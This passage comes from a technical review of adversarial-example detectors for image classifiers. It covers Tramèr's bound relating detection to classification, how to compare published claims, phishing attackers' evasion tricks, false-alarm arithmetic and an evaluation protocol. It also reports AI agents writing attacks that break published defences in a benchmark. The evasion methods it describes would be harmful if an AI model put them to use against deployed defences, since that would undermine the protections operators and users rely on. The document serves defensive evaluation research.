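A one-dimensional example shows why the distance has to be halved. The clean image is at 0 and ε is 8. The system labels inputs from −3 to 3 correctly, flags all others between −8 and 8, and accepts wrong labels outside that range. It flags an input at 4, so the classifier searches within a distance of 4, from 0 to 8, and finds only correct labels. For an input at 5, the search runs from 1 to 9 and may return a wrong label from just beyond 8.

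Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The reverse construction turns a classifier that is right everywhere within ε/2 of x into a detector. The detector flags an input if the classifier labels any point within ε/2 of it differently. If the detector accepts an input x̂ at distance ε from x, the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of x̂ the same label as x̂. One of those points lies halfway between x̂ and x, where the classifier is right, so the label of x̂ is right as well. However, the detector also flags clean images that lie close to a boundary between labels, so its accuracy on clean images may fall as low as the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

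### How error rates carry over

The proof applies to each image separately, so it also covers real systems, which are never robust on every image. If the new classifier fails on an image at distance ε/2, the original system must fail on the same image at distance ε. If the original system is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, the new classifier therefore classifies at least 90% of them correctly under any attack at 4/255. The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the original system on clean images.

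Most papers on detectors report separate error rates rather than this combined figure. Tramèr therefore uses a lower bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate on clean images).

For example, a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 missed at most 19% of attacks at a false positive rate of at most 20%, and the classifier used with it mislabelled 5% of clean images. The bound is 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The true figure may be higher, since one image can contribute to more than one of the three errors.

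Limits proved for all classifiers carry over to detectors too. On some artificial tasks, for instance, every classifier that is very accurate on clean inputs must do badly under attack at distance ε. A detector for such a task must do equally badly at distance 2ε, or the construction would yield a classifier that breaks the limit. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the construction gives 2ε.)

### What published detectors imply

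Tramèr applied the bound to 14 published detectors and compared each with a leading robust classifier at half the distance. For 12 of them, the detection results implied a classifier more robust than the one used for comparison. None of the papers claimed such an advance. The table shows five detectors from the survey, including one that Miller and colleagues published in 2019:

| Detector | Image set and claimed budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Robust classifier at half the budget |
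|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Rejection with a generative classifier | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 26/255 | At least 80% | 44% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test of Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

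Not all the gaps were this wide. One ImageNet detector counted among the 12 because it implied an accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the comparison classifier.

Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, which largely explains the implausible results. Raghuram and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, but their results on handwritten digits could not have held against the best possible attack. They allowed changes with an L2 norm of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. With a change that large, an attacker can often turn the image into a real example of another digit.

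The last row of the table shows that a claim can be modest enough to pass the check and still be false, because the bound exposes only claims that are too good to be true. The noise test's results implied nothing remarkable, yet Hosseini and colleagues' imitation attack nearly always evaded the test.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, avoid the problem of weak attacks. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr found had a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255. These results suggest that, in practice, detection is about as robust as classification at twice the distance. Tramèr treats this evidence with some caution because unlimited computing time could plausibly produce better certificates.

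### Comparing a claim with today's classifiers

Suppose a new CIFAR-10 detector is reported to have 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ distance of 8/255. This would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best result at 4/255 without outside training data was about 79%, so the implied classifier would have beaten it by about 11 points.

Classifiers have since improved. The top network on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, dates from 2024 and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still reports it as first in the ranking. The second-ranked network scores 75.28% under RobustBench's standard set of attacks, but an attack adapted to its design reduces this to 73.10%.

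RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking at 4/255, so the leading network's accuracy at that budget has to be estimated. It must be at least 73.7%, the network's accuracy at RobustBench's larger budget, and at most 93.7%, its accuracy on clean images. For the classifiers behind Tramèr's 79%, the corresponding limits were about 64% and 88.5%, so 79% was about three fifths of the way from the lower limit to the upper. The same proportion for today's leading network gives about 86%. A claim of 90% would still be a record, but by about 4 points instead of 11.

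The comparison is more direct for detectors tested at 16/255, such as Lapid and colleagues' RADAR. RADAR has a false positive rate of 5%, and the most successful attack at that budget succeeded 6% of the time. If the classifier it protects mislabels 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, these results imply a robust accuracy of at least 100 − 5 − 6 − 6 = 83% at 8/255. That is 9 points above the best listed classifier, which is another reason to suspect that the attacks were too weak. Some attacks at smaller budgets succeeded 17% of the time. If they did so on CIFAR-10, the implied accuracy would fall to 72%, slightly below the best listed classifier.

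RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, so its figures can be compared with detection claims at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy robust classifiers lose on clean images, gives the highest RobustBench score as 62.12%. But classifiers can score higher than this. Bunzel notes that the ranking's newest entries date from 2024, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports about 71% for a very large network trained on far more data.

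Many detection claims are even more surprising when accuracy on clean images is considered. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in Bunzel's study averaged 87.5% on clean images, 7.6 points less than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The classifier that Tramèr constructs from a detector loses no accuracy on clean images compared with the detector. A claim that a detector is highly robust and rejects few clean images therefore implies a classifier that beats existing ones in both robustness and accuracy on clean images.

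### Does the search rule out a practical classifier?

The constructed classifier is far too slow to use. A change of up to 4/255 leaves each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values about nine possible settings. The search in step 2 would cover roughly 9³⁰⁷², or 10²⁹³¹, images. A gradient search might find an accepted point much sooner, but nothing guarantees that it would. (Trying it would still be a useful test. If the search started within ε/2 of a clean image and returned a wrong label, it would have found a successful attack on the detector within ε.)

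The main objection to Tramèr's argument is that a fast detector could exist even if no equally fast classifier does. Tramèr accepts that the proof does not rule this out. The proof also does not show that detection is hard for tasks where a robust classifier exists but is too hard to compute, because a detector for such a task would imply only another slow classifier.

Tramèr responds that a lack of computing time has not been what holds back robust classification. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the networks have enough capacity, but they do much worse on new images. This gap seems to come from a shortage of data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. If nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by letting it run longer, a detector that implies a very robust but slow classifier is about as surprising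 as one that implies a fast one.

Later results weaken this answer somewhat. In RobustBench's list, a 2021 network trained with 1 million computer-generated images reached 64.6%, a 2023 network with 50 million reached 70.7%, and the current leader used 300 million. None of them used extra photographs. The networks and training methods also changed, so the generated images cannot account for all of the improvement, but developers did gain robustness by using more computation on the same original data. They used it during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation only after an input arrives.

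The result also leaves detection with an advantage. An operator who faces attacks at 8/255 and can accept having some inputs flagged instead of classified needs a system about as hard to build as a classifier for 4/255. On the 2021 figures, classifiers reach 64% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255.

### Claims outside the proof

The proof applies to a system that withstands every allowed change to an image. Many designers claim less, for example that their detector catches certain listed attacks, or attacks by someone who does not know it exists. Such a claim implies nothing about robust classification, because other attacks may succeed. Tramèr treated results on fixed attacks as approximations of the worst case. This is fair when a paper presents its detector as robust, but unfair when the paper states a narrower aim.

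The argument also does not cover stateful detectors, which may accept an image one time and reject the same image another time, depending on earlier queries. The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The three usual norms satisfy it, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels altered, does not.

Another way around the limit is to let the defender see the test inputs before choosing a model. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines this with the option to reject inputs, using Tramèr's reverse construction to decide which ones. In theory, the method can handle perturbations three times as large as seeing the inputs alone allows, although it may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier the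 paper cites. The current RobustBench leader scores almost as high without rejecting any inputs or seeing them in advance.

### Detection and mitigation

A defender who detects a suspicious input can also work harder to try to answer it correctly, which is called mitigation. Gluch and Goldwasser found that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks, where one question can have many right answers. They reported this in April 2025, in the first version of the paper that is now Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss's *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*

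For one half of the equivalence, suppose a defender can work out the right label with extra effort. The defender can then compare it with the model's ordinary label and flag the input if they differ. This works because an image has only one right label. It doesn't work for text answers, because two different answers to a question may both be good, so a difference between them does not reveal an attack.

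Gluch and colleagues constructed an artificial generative task to show that the approaches are not always equivalent. Each question has a level ℓ. A correct answer is an item of level ℓ + √ℓ or higher, and it can serve as the next question. Reaching a higher level takes a long series of steps that cannot be done in parallel. Half of the questions are encrypted, which hides their level.

An attacker starts with an easy encrypted question and keeps feeding the model's answers back to it. If training took a million steps, after about 2,000 rounds the questions reach a level that the model cannot get beyond, and it gives a wrong answer. The attacker can tell when this happens because it holds the encryption key. To the defender, the question that caused the failure looks like any other encrypted question, so no rule for flagging inputs will help. Yet the defender can answer it correctly, without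 decrypting it, by doing around 1,000 more steps on it. On this task, detection is therefore harder than correct classification, although one might expect the option to decline an input to make it easier.

The October 2026 version examines when more computing power guarantees that the attacker succeeds. For classification, if one side's budget is roughly the square of the other's, there is always either an attack that fools every defender with the smaller budget or a defence that holds against every attacker with the smaller budget. The proof treats the contest as a game and shows that one side has a winning mixture of strategies. If the defender wins, the resulting defence again includes flagging any input on which two labels disagree. For the generative task, no such guarantee holds when the gap between budgets is smaller. It is an open question whether the guarantee can also fail for classification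 with a smaller gap.

These results do not settle the objection about slow classifiers. Gluch and colleagues let the attacker submit any input, not only a slightly changed photograph, and they judge a defence by how often it flags inputs overall. They do prove that work done after an input arrives can sometimes achieve what no fixed model can, and Tramèr had doubted that this kind of work would help. On real images, however, Croce and colleagues found in a 2022 evaluation, which Gluch and colleagues cite, that none of the tested defences that did extra work on each input improved on fixed models under adaptive attack, and all of them needed more computation.

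## Which attackers and error rates make a fair test?

Tramèr's proof does not rule out a detector that claims to stop only some attackers. Whether such a detector is worth running depends on who attacks the system, how often, and how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

### The dispute over attackers

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set out the stricter standard in their 2019 guidance, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They ask researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may rely on a secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, like a cryptographic key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that a defence must also withstand attacks not yet developed. The paper's attacks circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018.

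Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They reason that any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence should increase the resources an attacker needs. Attackers choose the least demanding method that works, and most know little about the system. A defence that stops only these attackers is therefore still useful.

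This argument supports a detector that stops ready-made attack tools only if real attackers resemble the ones in the test.

### What attackers of deployed systems do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that have been known for decades. NIST's example of a phishing detector appears to come from the same investigation.

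*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces a count of the tricks on 100 pages that got past a phishing detector. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages and blurred the logo on 23, and 13 pages had no logo. The researchers who made the count inferred these tactics from the pages, so they cannot be sure what the attackers intended or which change fooled the detector.

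Skilled attackers can also succeed without gradients. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners submitted last and the third-place team submitted first, so query counts alone don't measure how much time an attacker spends.

Deployed systems also limit what an attacker can learn. Facebook's spam detection, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that rely on many queries. Its response is delayed and combines several layers, which makes it harder to tell what triggered it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can neither inspect nor query network intrusion detectors. According to *Do Not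 Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacks on live cloud services also succeed less often than the rates above 95% in research papers suggest.

The evidence that real attackers avoid gradients is incomplete. A successful attack may leave no record, because the system accepts the input and nobody reviews it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues could study messages that had passed every security layer at five companies only because the recipients reported them. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their answer. Evidence for the opposite view is also weak. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to.

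Attackers who use simple methods are not necessarily easy to stop. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested similarity detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages. Phishpedia and PhishIntention use a Siamese network to compare a page's logo with stored logos of well-known brands, and VisualPhishNet uses a triplet network to compare whole screenshots. Here a close match is the warning sign, if the page is not on the brand's own website. The table gives detection rates with updated reference lists, and false positive rates from a separate test on 2,500 snapshots of popular legitimate sites:

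| Detector | Detected, familiar brands | Detected, all brands | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |

All three detectors did worse than in their designers' own tests. Attackers got past logo detectors by removing the logo or, in one example, by writing Facebook's name in capitals. The false alarms occurred largely because the detectors matched legitimate brands missing from the reference lists to brands on the lists.

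An attacker can also evade detection without targeting the comparison itself. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues made logos appear only after the detector had taken its screenshot. In some settings, this cut the detection rates of Phishpedia and PhishIntention from 100% to 0%.

These cases weaken the usual argument for testing with ready-made attacks. Such tests often assume an attacker who has the classifier's weights but ignores the detector. Someone might attack a widely shared open classifier this way, but the phishers on record did not. A detector that catches 97% of PGD images may still miss blurred logos. Attackers also don't need gradients to search for weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

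### False alarms when attacks are rare

Published tests usually contain as many perturbed images as clean ones, but attacks on a real service may be rare. In one CIFAR-10 test of AEPECKER, Zuo and colleagues reported a detection rate of 97.1% and a false positive rate of 5.5%. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 inputs are perturbed:

- The detector correctly flags 100 × 0.971, or about 97 perturbed inputs.
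- It wrongly flags 99,900 × 0.055, or about 5,495 clean inputs.
- The share of flags that are right is 97 / (97 + 5,495), or 1.7%.

When there are 999 clean inputs for every perturbed one, only about one in 58 of the detector's flags is right. In the published test, which used 1,000 images of each kind, 94.6% of its flags were right. The share falls because there are far more clean inputs to flag by mistake, not because the detector is worse. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that most images in practice should be clean and that the false positive rate is therefore very important.

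In general, if p is the share of inputs that are perturbed, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Many of the tests on other detectors used a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, only 2% of a detector's flags would be correct, even if it caught every attack. For half of AEPECKER's flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

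Showing that a detector has such a low rate takes a large test. If it flags none of n clean images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. One version of AEPECKER flagged none of 1,000 clean images, so its rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would raise about 300 false alarms per 100,000 inputs, and only a quarter of its flags would be right. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms.

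How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged images. If an analyst spent one minute on each, checking all 5,592 would take 93 hours. With AEPECKER, the classifier can label a repaired copy instead. If 95.6% of the wrongly flagged images kept the right label, as clean images did in its designers' test, about 240 would be mislabeled. That is far fewer than the 5,495 that would be wrongly refused if every flagged image were rejected, but still more than twice the number of attacks.

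A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example, it reduces the perturbed share of inputs reaching the classifier from one in 1,000 to about one in 32,500. That benefit depends on attackers continuing to send images like those in the test.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If a detector catches 97% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 30 gets through is

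1 − 0.97³⁰ = 0.60, or 60%.

An attacker would have an even chance of evading the detector at least once after about 23 attempts. To keep that chance below 5% over 30 attempts, the detector would have to catch 99.8% of them.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low. A detector with no randomness always gives the same answer for the same image, so sending one image 30 times leaves the attacker's chance of success at 3%. Small variations on one image may also succeed or fail together. A service that blocks an account after a few flags may stop the attacker before 30 attempts.

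An average detection rate can hide an attack that succeeds much more often than the others. Suppose a detector catches every image from attack A but only 40% of those from attack B, and attack B supplies 5% of the test images. The overall detection rate is 95% + 2% = 97%. An attacker who uses only attack B has a 60% chance of getting through on one attempt and a 94% chance of getting through at least once in three. Attackers can also use each rejection to improve the next attempt, as in Feng and colleagues' attacks on stateful detectors, so that later attempts become more likely to succeed.

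### Four detectors against the 2019 guidance

Besides an attacker who knows the defence, the 2019 guidance asks for an exact statement of that attacker's abilities, attacks designed for the defence, and public code and trained models. A defence that rejects inputs should also report how it affects clean ones. The table applies these criteria to AEPECKER, the detector in Khalil's thesis, BEYOND from He and colleagues, and U-CAN from Mizrahi and colleagues:

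| Detector | What the attacker knows | Detector in the attack's loss? | Image sets | False positive rate | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEPECKER | The classifier, plus the inpainting step in one test | No | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% to 5.5% | No link in the paper |
| Khalil's detector | Black-box and white-box tests | Not stated in the abstract | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | None in the abstract | No link in the abstract |
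| BEYOND | The classifier only, or the classifier and the detector | Yes, in the adaptive tests | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | Fixed at 5% | No link in the 2022 paper |
| U-CAN | The classifier only | No | CIFAR-10, 45 mammal species, six ImageNet classes | Not shown by its F1 scores | No link in the abstract |

BEYOND comes closest to following the guidance, and it is the only one of the four methods with a clearly documented failure, which occurs at larger budgets. AEPECKER has better published figures, but nobody computed a gradient through its Siamese network. Ranking the methods by published detection rates would therefore favor the one that faced an easier test. Khalil's thesis uses the label "white-box", but this could refer to the classifier alone, so it is unclear whether the attacks also used gradients from the Siamese network. The base-rate calculation is possible only for AEPECKER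 and BEYOND.

Public code helps outsiders run attacks a designer left out, but it is often missing or unusable. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only half had public code. In a later study of 211 defence papers with public code, researchers spent a few hours on each and got the code running for only 46.

### AI agents that write attacks

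That later study, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI agents could break published defences unaided. Breaking a defence had previously needed an expert. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to attack most image defences was for a person to write code for the particular defence and run it.

Of the benchmark's 75 defences, 51 use published research code and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course. Some are detectors. An agent can use the defence's source code and must perturb 1,000 images within a fixed L∞ budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The agent succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on clean images. The agent first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends that to an iterative attack.

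The table combines results from the March 2025 version with the final figures that Carlini and colleagues presented at a conference later that year:

| Agent | Research code broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Most of the failures on research code are little evidence of how strong the defences are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 defences. In 20 of those cases it could not get the defence to run in the required form, and in another nine it could not make the defence differentiable. No agent in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Better programming would fix these problems without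 any new idea about attacks.

The results are also old for this field. The online results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the final paper's figures stop at Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so 37% should be treated as a minimum. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attack algorithms, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods in white-box attacks on language models. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

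Cheap adaptive attacks weaken part of the argument based on unskilled attackers. In the March version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, so a designer can no longer assume that few people have the skill to write an attack for a particular detector. But the agents in the benchmark had the defence's code, and lack of access still protects some systems. An attacker without the detector's weights would need a substitute network or many queries, though an agent could help with those too. Simple tricks such as blurring a logo will also remain common wherever they work, because they cost even less.

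### A protocol for both sides

A fair test would report a separate result for each kind of attacker, so readers who disagree about which attackers matter can still use the data.

1. **State the claim before testing.** Specify what the attacker knows, which changes they may make and how many attempts they get. List anything that must stay secret, and explain how the operator would replace it after a leak.
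2. **Set the threshold on clean inputs alone.** Use inputs like those the service will receive, including unusual ones, and enough of them to support the claimed false positive rate. Report the expected number of false alarms per 100,000 inputs, and the share of flags that would be right if attacks made up 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of traffic.
3. **Test simple attacks.** Include ready-made tools and the visible tricks that attackers already use in the same field. Keep some of them out of the detector's training and tuning.
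4. **Test repeated black-box attempts.** Let the attacker see the system's responses and adjust. Report how many attacks succeed within 1, 30 and 1,000 attempts, with any bans or delays in force.
5. **Test an attacker with full knowledge.** Put the detector in the attack's loss, try several attacks at several budgets, and count an image as lost if any of them succeeds. If success falls as the budget grows, the search is too weak and the test should continue.
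6. **Invite others to attack.** Release working code and weights, and give them to outside researchers and AI agents with a stated limit on money and computing time. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, explain why the limit matters: comparisons that allow attacks different amounts of computation give biased and overly optimistic results. An operator who relies on secrecy can deploy a separately trained copy with different weights.
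7. **Match the claim to the results.** Name the attackers that the detector withstood, and report the failures next to the successes.

Suppose a detector catches 97% of simple attacks with a false positive rate of 0.05%, but fails step 5. If 100 of every 100,000 inputs were simple attacks, it would correctly flag 97 of them and wrongly flag about 50 clean inputs. An operator could reasonably use it to filter such attacks, while critics could cite the same report as evidence that it does not stop an informed attacker.
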